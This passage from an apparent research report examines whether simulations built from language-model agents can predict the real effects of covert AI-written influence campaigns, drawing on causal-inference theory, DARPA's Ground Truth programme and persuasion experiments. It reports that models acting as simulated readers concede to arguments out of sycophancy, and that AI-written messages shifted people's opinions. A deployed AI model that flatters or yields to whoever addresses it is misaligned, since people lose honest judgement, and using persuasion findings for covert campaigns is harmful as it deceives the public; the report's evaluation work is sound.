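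Builders of language-model agents could make the same mistake when they write personas. Suppose the members of one political group on a platform use a certain hashtag only because they copy each other. A researcher might write a liking for the hashtag into every persona from that group. The simulation would match the data, but its agents would keep using the hashtag whatever their neighbours did. It would therefore underestimate the effect of a campaign that persuades a few members to switch and relies on the others to copy them.

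### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. For Ana and Ben, a question about seeing is how often Ben posts after Ana does. A question about doing is how often he would post if a campaign made her post. A question about imagining is whether Ben, who posted after the campaign, would have posted without it.

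*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that complete answers at one level of the hierarchy almost never determine the answers at the level above. Observations never determine the effects of all interventions, because for any model there is another that makes the same predictions about observations but different ones about some intervention. A complete account of what interventions do does determine the observations, since it includes what happens when nobody intervenes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes moving down the levels as a kind of projection, in which different answers at a higher level can produce the same answers at a lower one.

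Observations can even suggest the wrong direction for an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a drug that helps the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with a symptom that only resistant patients show, so most people who take the drug benefit, even though it would harm most patients if everyone took it.

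| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival under the doctors' own prescribing | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone received the same treatment | 25% | 40% |

Patients who took the drug survived much more often than those who didn't, yet giving it to everyone would reduce survival by 15 percentage points. Data from influence operations can mislead in the same way because operators choose whom to target. If they post mainly in communities that already agree with them, people who saw the posts will hold the campaign's view more often than people who didn't, even if the posts make most readers less likely to hold it. A simulation fitted to records of who saw the posts and what they believed could then predict that a wider campaign would succeed when it would backfire.

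A simulation always produces some answer to a question about doing, because its rules specify what each agent does in any situation. The theorem means that even a perfect match with observations is not enough to show that this answer is right. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations combined with assumptions about the mechanism often do give the answer, so the theorem is not a general impossibility result. For example, if a researcher knew that no hidden trait connected Ana and Ben, the researcher could work out from the records alone that the campaign makes Ben post 68% of the time.

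### When people adapt to the campaign

A model can describe ordinary behaviour correctly and still fail when a campaign changes that behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models governments used to evaluate policies. Unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some forecasting models treated this as a lasting trade-off that a government could exploit. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so when policy changes, people change how they make decisions, and the relationships the model was fitted to change too.

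Suppose the contagion model is correct, and Ben often posts after Ana does because she posts only when the topic is worth discussing. Once a campaign makes her account post regardless, her posts no longer indicate that a topic is worth discussing. The campaign's effect stays at 18 points if Ben doesn't realise this, but if he does, he might go back to posting half the time, and the effect would fall to zero. Records from before the campaign can't show which will happen.

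This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies equally to the second and third premises of the certification argument. It is weaker for a short, well-hidden campaign, because people can't adapt to something they haven't noticed. It is stronger if AI-generated campaigns become so common that users start to distrust unfamiliar accounts. Moderators and ranking algorithms may also respond.

Many economists responded by building models from people's preferences and expectations, which they hoped would stay the same when policies changed. The equivalent for a social platform would be an agent that decides how far to trust each account and updates that judgement as it learns more, instead of sharing with a fixed probability. But if trust rarely changes in ordinary traffic, the data will provide little evidence of how quickly it should change during a campaign. The field vole team had the same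 difficulty with infanticide, because they could change its frequency in the model without affecting the fit.

### Ways to narrow the set of models

Modellers can test the models against more than one pattern. Suppose the records cover two days, the hidden trait lasts for both, and the contagion model restarts each day. Ana posts on both days with probability 0.34 in the shared-interest model and 0.25 in the contagion model. If the real figure is 0.34, modellers can reject this version of the contagion model.

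However, a contagion model could still fit the data if each user's chance of posting depended on everything the pair had posted so far. After three posts by the pair, for instance, Ben would have to post with probability 0.79. Such a model can match records of any length without a hidden trait. Matching several patterns, as in pattern-oriented modelling, therefore works only if researchers have independent reasons to rule out such alternatives. They might know, for example, that users almost never see posts more than a day old. The patterns must also depend on the parts of the model that determine how agents respond to a campaign.

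Measuring the hidden trait would be more direct. If a survey identified the pairs with a shared interest, the shared-interest model would predict that Ben posts 80% of the time in those pairs whether or not Ana did. The contagion model would still predict 68% if she did and 32% if she didn't. Shalizi and Thomas show that it is enough to record either the traits that drive behaviour or those that drive which ties form. When researchers can record neither, they suggest using clusters in the network as a stand-in for hidden traits. This generally can't remove the error. Using clusters might reduce the error when combined with bounds on how large the effect could be, but could also increase it if the researcher misjudges how the network is divided.

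A natural experiment is an event that changes some people's behaviour for reasons unrelated to their traits. Suppose a technical fault stops Ana from posting. Ben then posts 50% of the time in the shared-interest model and 32% of the time in the contagion model. With 100 such pairs, we would expect 50 of the second users to post under the shared-interest model and 32 under the contagion model. Chance would typically shift either number by about five, so even a small natural experiment could usually distinguish the two models, provided the fault doesn't affect Ben or coincide with news about the topic.

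The fault also removes posts, whereas a campaign adds them. Learning what Ben does when Ana is silenced rules out one of these two models. But without assumptions about the mechanism, the probability that Ben posts when Ana is forced to post could still be anywhere from 34% to 84%.

Knowing how posts reach users can also rule out models. A researcher with the platform's records of what appeared in each feed can check whether Ben could have seen Ana's post. If he is just as likely to post after she does when her post never reached his feed, contagion through the feed doesn't explain why he posts after her. Public data rarely include these records.

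Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, offer a way to tell when the set of models is narrow enough:

1. List the candidate models that fit the observations.
2. Find an intervention about which at least two of them disagree.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every model that predicted the wrong result.
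4. Repeat until the remaining models agree about every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost, where the cost reflects how far an intervention departs from what researchers observed.

If the true model was on the list, every remaining model makes correct predictions for all those interventions, including the ones nobody tried. Researchers therefore don't need to identify the correct mechanism.

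Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that read images of three digits. The ink colour varied with the digit, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no mistakes on held-out images. But when the team edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

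The guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. When a network did not use an internal unit that every candidate model used, some certificates were wrong without any warning, although 20 further random edits exposed 69% of these failures. A list of models of human social behaviour is much less likely to include the true one. For an influence operation, step 3 would also require experimenting on real people, which researchers hoped to avoid by using a simulation.

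### DARPA's Ground Truth programme

On a real platform, researchers can't check whether they have found the right mechanism, because nobody knows what it is. DARPA's Ground Truth programme used simulated societies whose rules the organisers knew. The aim was to test the methods social scientists use to study real societies (Naugle, 2020, *DARPA Ground Truth Program Overview*).

Four teams built the simulations, which covered urban life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. In the urban simulation, residents travelled to work and restaurants, earned money, made friends and could catch a disease. Research teams led by the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University then studied the simulations without seeing their rules, but could request surveys, observations and experiments.

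Each team had to explain a world by drawing a graph of its variables and the causal links between them, predict what would happen, and prescribe actions to achieve a goal. The programme ran these tests in three phases. Accuracy in the first phase was lower than the organisers had hoped, so in the second they provided much more data and kept the rules almost the same. In the third phase the worlds became more complex, but the teams received even more data.

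*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The table shows the third phase, with Chicago's score first in each cell and Johns Hopkins's second.

| World | True causal links found | Proposed links that were true | Acceptable predictions | Acceptable prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | 17%, 15% | 19%, 26% | 32%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
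| Financial governance | 15%, 15% | 34%, 28% | 50%, 75% | 33%, 83% |
| Disaster response | 7%, 16% | 13%, 18% | 44%, 31% | 83%, 66% |
| Geopolitical conflict | 11%, 13% | 2%, 9% | Not scored | Not scored |

In every world and all three phases, each team found at most 27% of the true links, and at least 57% of the links it proposed were wrong. The task was hard partly because the teams first had to discover which variables existed. Researchers who build a social network simulation face a similar task with less opportunity to experiment, so these results are a reason to doubt that they will find the right mechanism just by studying data.

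In the urban world, however, all of both teams' prescriptions in the third phase were acceptable, although neither team had found more than 17% of the causal links. In *Does big data serve policy?*, an account of the Chicago team's experience, Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022) also conclude that imperfect knowledge can be enough for robust prediction if researchers combine several approaches. The second premise of the certification argument may therefore require a simulation to get only the relevant mechanisms right, rather than most of them.

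But these teams could run experiments inside the worlds they studied, so their success doesn't show that someone could choose good interventions from observations alone. They also told the organisers that their methods for prediction and prescription largely ignored the causal graphs. The questions differed so much between worlds that the scores aren't comparable.

Naugle and colleagues tested whether teams that better understood a world's causes also did better on the later prediction and prescription tests. On its own, causal understanding explained 1% of the variation in prediction scores and 9% in prescription scores. It mattered much more for prescription when the analysis also included the worlds' complexity. However, each test had only 18 results, from two teams, three scored worlds and three phases, which is too few to settle the question.

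More data didn't reliably reveal more causal links. A third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, analysed the first-phase worlds using each of the other two teams' data, and then using all the data the simulations had generated. In the disaster world, it found 14% and 16% of the causal links with the other teams' data and 26% with the full data. In the financial world, the figure fell from 3% and 5% to 2%.

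Familiar labels also caused mistakes. According to Graziul and colleagues, variable names led analysts to assume relationships from real life that often weren't in the simulation. Anyone interpreting a simulation of a social platform runs a similar risk, because calling a piece of code "trust" or an agent "a conservative voter" doesn't make it behave like the real thing.

### Mechanism plausibility in language-model simulations

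Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, propose a scale for judging whether a simulation plausibly explains what it reproduces. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales work as a slide rule and can multiply as well as a person can. But most people don't multiply that way, so the sticks would be useless for predicting the mistakes a tired person makes.

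The scale has four levels, which Zhao and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical simulation of polarisation on social media.

| Level | What the modellers provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation with no defined pattern to reproduce | Language-model agents post, reply and share freely |
| 1 | A measurable pattern that the simulation reproduces | Opinions form clusters, and people find the posts believable |
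| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, and a statement of which real things the parts of the simulation represent | Agents engage with views like their own, and the feed amplifies popular posts |
| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | Survey data determine the agents' views, and weaker amplification reduces polarisation, as in earlier empirical research |

Zhao and colleagues argue that a level 1 simulation cannot test what would happen under new conditions. Modellers can add a campaign and run the simulation again, but the polarisation might come from the prompts, the network or the feed, and they have given no reason to think that the same cause operates on a real platform. Many published simulations go little further than level 1. In Larooij and Törnberg's review, 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on whether the output seemed believable.

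The scale is better at revealing missing evidence than at choosing between rival explanations. Both models of Ana and Ben would reach level 2, because each proposes a cause and states what its parts represent. A researcher could cite the four observed probabilities as support for either model. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the evidence could in principle disprove the hypothesis, and these probabilities meet that test. A stricter test would be whether the evidence would have looked different if a rival hypothesis were true.

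This limits what a team can learn by switching off parts of its own simulation. If polarisation falls when the feed stops amplifying popular posts, the feed is a cause of polarisation in the simulation. The result is evidence about a real platform only if researchers have seen a similar change there, which is why the level 3 example's comparison with empirical research is important.

People who use simulations may still take a match with real data as a reason to trust other results. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project to develop simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners were sceptical of the predictions even when the agents behaved believably, and used the simulations more for brainstorming than for prediction. After one simulation matched a real graduation ceremony, the planners began to trust the simulations more and were willing to consider simulated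 results for situations that hadn't happened. A ceremony is fairly close to the crowd movements that emergency planners care about, but ordinary traffic on a platform may be much less informative about how people respond to covert persuasion.

Zhao and colleagues also found that studies often use evidence about individual agents to support claims about the whole simulation. Showing that an agent can remember facts, for example, confirms that its memory component works, but not that the simulated network becomes polarised for the same reasons as a real one. To study a campaign's effect on opinion, researchers need evidence that the agents respond to persuasive messages the way people do.

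## Whether language-model agents change their minds as people do

The third premise of the certification argument is that a simulation's mechanisms still hold when the input is a new AI-generated campaign. With language-model agents, the most important mechanism is how an agent reacts to a message. Researchers can test this without a network by showing a single agent a message and comparing its reaction with the reactions of people who read the same message.

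### Four things an agent can get right

A test of an influence operation depends on whether the agents change their opinions after a message as much as people do, but this is harder to check than other similarities. Researchers need only a survey or a collection of posts to check whether the agents' opinions have the same average and spread as those of the people they represent, or whether each agent writes like a particular person. To measure a change of opinion, they usually need an experiment in which some people see the message and others don't.

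An agent can succeed on the first three and fail on the fourth because a treatment effect is a difference between two conditions. Suppose a message raises people's average support for a policy from 50 to 52 on a 100-point scale, and a researcher has two simulations:

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Simulation A | 60 | 62 | 2 |
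| Simulation B | 48 | 54 | 6 |

Simulation A is wrong about people's opinions by 10 points, but the error is the same in both conditions, so it cancels out of the estimated effect. Simulation B is wrong by 2 points, but in opposite directions in the two conditions, so its estimated effect is three times too large. A researcher who compared the agents' opinions with a survey would choose B. Comparing the spread of opinions or the style of posts wouldn't reveal the problem either, since agents could match people perfectly on both before the message arrives and then all be persuaded by it.

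### Averages, spread and caricature

Even the spread of opinions is hard to reproduce. The Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a simulation might put the figures at 90% and 10%. If the groups are the same size, average support would still be 50%, but a simulated campaign would find far fewer dissenters in each group than a real one would.

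Personas may be part of the cause. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) built a Twitter-like network of 500 GPT-4o mini agents, with personas based on a large survey of American voters. If a respondent had rated a politician above 90 out of 100, for instance, the persona included a statement that the agent loved that politician. Half of each agent's feed came from an algorithm that favoured posts by the other party's supporters.

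Agents with full personas formed almost no links across party lines, whereas earlier research on Twitter had found that 20–33% of follows crossed them. Michailidis and Santos then deleted each agent's party identity and the lists of people and institutions it loved or hated. Cross-party links increased significantly, and increased further when they also deleted how the agent had voted. The agents still had liberal or conservative views and opinions about the country's main problems. Deleting the same statements only from the agents' public profiles made little difference, so the change came from what each agent was told about itself.

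Michailidis and Santos conclude that language models treat a persona's statements as instructions. Party may be one of only 15 lines in a persona, whereas it is one of thousands of facts about a real voter. An agent that treats its party label as an instruction may reject any message from the other side, however good the argument, so a simulation could underestimate the effect of a campaign aimed at the other party's voters. Deleting lines from the personas until the network has a realistic number of cross-party links might not fix this, because nobody has checked whether agents with shorter personas respond to arguments as voters do.

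### Imitating how a person writes

Researchers can show a model what a person has written instead of describing that person. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tried to reproduce politicians' posts on X and ordinary users' replies. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how much two texts overlap in words and phrases, on a scale from 0 to 1. For English replies, a small Llama model scored 0.019 with only examples in its prompt and 0.239 after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data. In German, fine-tuning raised the score only from 0.005 to 0.021.

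The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 98% of the time in English and 70% in German, in tests where half the posts had received a reply from the user. But the researchers assumed that a user who hadn't replied to a post had decided to ignore it, though the user may never have seen it.

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, suggests that little of this success depends on knowing the individual. The researchers had models predict a user's latest reply from up to 29 earlier ones, from a biography that another model had inferred from those replies, or from both. They fine-tuned the models on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others in each of three languages. The table shows how much the predicted replies differed in meaning from the real ones for Llama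 3.1 8B in English (lower is better).

| Information about the user | Prompting only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

The fine-tuned model did about as well with no information about the user (0.418) as the prompted model did with all of it (0.420). Much of the improvement from fine-tuning therefore came from learning what replies on X generally look like. Past replies also helped the prompted model far more than a biography did, which is a reason to doubt simulations that define agents only by a written persona.

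Fine-tuning can make replies more realistic in style but less realistic in content. In Luxembourgish, it made the length of the replies more realistic and increased their word overlap with the real ones, but their meaning became less similar to that of the real replies.

These scores also don't measure opinions directly. For example, one user replied "LOL" to a post about NASA declaring July the hottest month on record. The prompted model replied that this was true only in the land of make-believe, which clearly expresses disbelief. The fine-tuned model wrote "LOL the Moon???", which makes little sense but scored twice as close to the real reply. Neither study measured whether a user's view changed after reading a post.

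### Digital twins of individuals

A digital twin is an agent built to answer as one particular person would, often from that person's answers to a long survey. Twins could in principle avoid caricature because they contain much more detail than a typical persona, but the results so far are discouraging. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which twins did not replicate the views of the people they were based on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with humans in a series of preregistered studies, including one on nudges against misinformation, and identifies five systematic distortions.

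Even if a person's simulated twin gives all the right answers, researchers can't directly check whether a campaign's message changes the twin's answers as much as the person's. The person either sees the message or doesn't, so researchers can check the twin's answer in only one of those conditions. Asking people before and after a message comes close to measuring the difference, but opinions can shift for other reasons in between, and the first question can influence the second answer. Experiments avoid needing both outcomes from the same person by comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups.

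### Realistic answers and accurate effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used such an experiment to test whether realistic agents also respond realistically. Researchers had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 exercises or messages about climate change, or to none. They then measured people's belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and how many trees they earned in a task that rewarded effort with tree planting.

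Li and Ji gave a language model a profile of each participant that included age, education, politics and household possessions, along with the text of any message the person had seen. The model then predicted the person's answers. Li and Ji compared GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku with two regressions fitted to human data. All outcomes were on a 100-point scale.

| Average error | Language models | Regressions |
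|---|---|---|
| In individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 to 23.7 points |
| In the effects of messages | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted people's answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors on treatment effects were twice as large as the regressions'. Across countries, the models' errors on answers were barely related to their errors on treatment effects (rank correlation 0.10).

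Some of the error comes from noise in the human data. The experiment averaged about 80 people per condition in each country (59,508 divided by 62 countries and 12 conditions). If people's answers typically differ by 25 points, chance alone would shift each measured effect by about four points, which is close to the regressions' total error. This noise probably also weakens the correlation, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.10. But it can't explain why the language models did so much worse than the regressions on the same data.

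The most practical result is that a prompt can make a model's answers more realistic while making its predictions of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried several prompts on people who had seen no message, as a researcher with only survey data would. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included the real answers of six similar people. It increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt instructed the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation. It did not consistently make the answers more realistic, but it reduced the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations.

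The models also linked attitudes and actions too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and earning trees was 0.11 among the human participants but 0.39 with GPT-4o mini. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, GPT-4o mini's predictions of attitudes generally shifted in the right direction, but its predictions of action showed no consistent pattern. A simulation with this flaw could be misleading about whether a campaign would get people to donate, vote or protest, even if it were right about their opinions.

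Li and Ji found a similarly inconsistent link between realism and accuracy in two more climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. All three language models were small and are now old, so newer ones may estimate effects better. But even with better models, matching survey data wouldn't test whether the estimated treatment effects are accurate.

### Predicting the results of survey experiments

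Some studies have directly tested whether language models can predict treatment effects, with impressive results. The largest is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), which began as a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The published version covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The team prompted GPT-4 to answer as a sample of Americans would in each condition, then estimated each effect by subtracting one condition's average from another's.

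In the working paper, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85, so after rescaling, the simulated effects would account for about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation among the real ones. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They remained accurate for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy didn't come only from memorized results.

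Other studies used different measures of success, so one can't compare their figures directly:

- Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked for forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.
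- Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on a second factor.
- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics, which take place in everyday settings, with 78% accuracy. Experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were harder.
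- Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it hadn't seen, this improved the match with the distribution of human answers by 36%. That is an improvement in realism, which by Li and Ji's results may not carry over to treatment effects.

As with TeleTwin's daily message volumes, a simulation can have a high correlation with real results and still make large errors in size. If it doubled every effect, it would still rank the messages correctly and have a correlation of 1. Ashokkumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4, which systematically overestimated effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study, put the overestimate at a factor of about two.

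Doubled estimates are harmless if a researcher only wants to know which message works best, but they matter if the researcher wants to know whether a campaign is dangerous enough to need a response. The error can also grow when the agents are part of a network. If each share of a post leads on average to 0.4 further shares, one original post results in 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, posts in total. If simulated users are twice as likely to share, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, which overstates the campaign's reach by a factor of three.

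The correlation may also overstate how well a model can rank similar messages. Suppose researchers test three messages on each of two topics:

| | Real effects | Simulated effects |
|---|---|---|
| Topic on which people are hard to move | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Topic on which people are easy to move | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |

The correlation across all six messages is 0.95, because the simulation correctly distinguishes the two topics. But it ranks the messages within each topic in exactly the wrong order, and anyone comparing versions of one campaign needs that ranking to be right. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that typically test many interventions on the same outcome. GPT-4 still did about as well in those studies as the pooled forecasts of experts.

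The success is also more limited outside surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is generally optimistic, but notes that the working paper's correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effects between demographic groups. A covert campaign resembles a field experiment more than a survey, because people come across its posts among others, and nobody asks them to read carefully and then give an opinion.

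If simulations always overestimated opinion change by a factor of two, researchers could halve their results. They would first need human experiments on similar messages and audiences to establish that factor.

### Judging arguments that changed real minds

A model can get average effects roughly right even if it is wrong about which arguments persuade which people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested individual cases using 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that changed their view. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind.

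Eight language models judged each reply separately, playing the role of the original poster. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. GPT-5.5, the best model, agreed with the posters 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o mini, agreed about 54% of the time, for a kappa of 0.079.

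Models with similar overall accuracy made very different mistakes. The error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave in to about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 to about 33%, when the real figure was 50%. A researcher could therefore make a simulated audience look gullible or stubborn just by choosing a different model.

The role assigned in the prompt mattered even more. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with each model as an outside observer predicting whether the reply would change the poster's mind. All eight models became more resistant, and Gemini's figure fell from about 80% to about 20% for the same replies.

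Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A model in the poster's role receives the challenger's argument as if from a user, and may concede for that reason. When the model is an observer, the argument isn't addressed to it, so this tendency doesn't apply. People tend to show the opposite pattern, believing that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

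The models also responded to somewhat different features of the text:

| Feature of the reply | Real posters | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Contains links | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Uses words that aren't in the original post | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Uses assertive words such as "certainly" | More persuasive | No clear effect |
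| Uses "we" and "our" | No clear effect | Less persuasive |

Purely emotional appeals succeeded 42% of the time with people but an average of 24% of the time with the models. Only about 60 replies relied on emotion alone, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

It would be unfair to expect a perfect score on this test. The models were given only one post from each poster, and a human reader with the same information would also make many mistakes. Some posters may have been persuaded without acknowledging it, or only after further discussion. But these problems don't explain why the same model accepted four times as many arguments in one role as in the other. Builders of simulated audiences normally use the role in which the model accepts more arguments.

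### Following a belief through a conversation

Persuasion often takes more than one message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a claim, such as that social media make people stupid. GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side, and participants rated the claim again after each of its messages.

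The main comparison included 171 people. GPT-5 changed opinions significantly more than conversations on unrelated topics did, whether it discussed preset claims by text (32 people), preset claims by voice (24) or participants' own decisions, such as whether to leave a job (106). These numbers seem to leave only nine people in the control group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Among 84 people whose beliefs the team traced in detail, 44 ended only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then moved partly back.

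A simulation could match the average of these two groups without containing anyone like the people in either. Moore and colleagues therefore built a simulator that keeps an explicit record of an agent's beliefs. For each claim, it has a Bayesian network, a set of related beliefs with probabilities that depend on one another. Believing that short videos reduce attention spans, for instance, makes it more likely that an agent believes social media make people stupid. Each message goes through three steps:

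1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments and identifies which beliefs each one supports or undermines.
2. A fixed formula adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs. The size of each adjustment depends on how relevant the argument is and on whether the agent is more susceptible to logic, emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

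The team compared this simulator with an ordinary language-model agent and with one that had the belief network described in its prompt but no formula.

| | Belief-tracing simulator | Ordinary agent | Agent with network in prompt | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How human the conversation looked to GPT-5.4 (0–100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting people's beliefs (0–1) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
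| Extra movement when the persuader only asserts the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | Not tested |

The high score in the first row means that another language model rated the simulator's conversations and belief changes as humanlike, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. For the second row, Moore and colleagues started each simulator with a real person's beliefs and compared the outcome with that of another person who had started with similar beliefs. The three simulators were almost equally accurate on this test, but it covered only one claim, and the team treats the result as a pilot.

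All three simulators also predicted people with smaller errors than real people did when one person was used to predict another. This doesn't show that the simulators are more humanlike than real people, because predicting the average reduces error even if it ignores how much people vary. For example, if people who start alike end up at 40, 50 or 60 with equal probability, a simulator that always predicts 50 is off by 6.7 points on average, while using a randomly chosen person as the prediction is off by 8.9.

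The third row is more informative. Moore and colleagues replaced the persuader with a program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Both ordinary language-model agents changed their views more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition raised an agent's agreement with a claim about internet censorship from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 had left it at 3%. The belief-tracing simulator changed its views less in response to repetition than to arguments. The team didn't test the program on people in this comparison, but people seem very unlikely to find it more convincing than GPT-5.

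The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues ranked the repeating program, which makes no arguments, against models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic. The program came second of six with the ordinary agent, first with the agent that had the network in its prompt, and last with the belief-tracing simulator. A researcher using either of the first two simulators to find the most dangerous campaign would have ranked the program above most or all of the leading AI models.

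### When one model writes the campaign and plays the audience

Using one language model both to write a campaign's posts and to decide how the audience reacts is convenient, but it might make the simulated campaign work better than it would on people. The model presumably writes what it treats as a good argument, and agents running on the same model are likely to apply similar standards. Shared preferences could also distort the ranking of messages. Chen and colleagues' results suggest, for example, that simulated readers would prefer a post that stays close to their own words, while real readers would prefer one that adds something new.

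Researchers could test for this by having two families of models each write a campaign and play an audience. The figures below are invented to illustrate the test.

| Effect of the campaign, in points | Audience from family A | Audience from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign written by family A | 12 | 8 |
| Campaign written by family B | 7 | 11 |

The average effect is 11.5 points when the author and audience belong to the same family and 7.5 when they don't, so a match adds 4 points. Because each family appears equally often as author and as audience in both averages, this difference can't be due to one family writing better or another being easier to persuade.

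However, using different model families may not solve the problem. The eight models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark came from several developers, but they agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the human posters. If all language models share some preferences, those preferences would raise every figure in the table, and comparing families would not reveal them.

To detect those preferences, researchers would also need human readers and human-written posts. Suppose AI-written posts move simulated readers 9 points and real readers 4, while human-written posts move them 6 and 4. The simulation then exaggerates the effect of AI-written posts by 5 points and that of human-written posts by 2. The 3-point difference would suggest that simulated readers are especially swayed by AI-written text.

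In Moore and colleagues' study, GPT models both supplied the language parts of the belief-tracing simulator and judged how human it looked. A preference for GPT-written text could help explain why the simulator scored as high as real people. But such a preference can't be the only reason simulated audiences overreact, since the ordinary agents were also swayed by a one-sentence template that the researchers wrote themselves.

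## Comparing simulated effects with effects on real audiences

To tell whether a simulated audience overreacts to a campaign, researchers need a real effect to compare with the simulated one. A covert trial on a real platform would mean deceiving the public, so they must rely on evidence about parts of the process. Persuasion experiments measure how much a message changes the minds of people who read it, and studies of real campaigns record how many people saw the posts. Researchers can also run harmless experiments on people's feeds, such as adding news, and check whether simulated users respond the same way.

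### Experiments on AI persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with a model that argued for an assigned position. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised agreement with the position it argued for by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

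Influence operations often rely on posts, which people read without having a conversation. Some participants in these experiments read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. Conversations were more persuasive than messages by 41% (2.9 points) for GPT-4o and 52% (3.6 points) for GPT-4.5, so the messages must have moved opinions by about 7 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36–42% of the change in their opinions.

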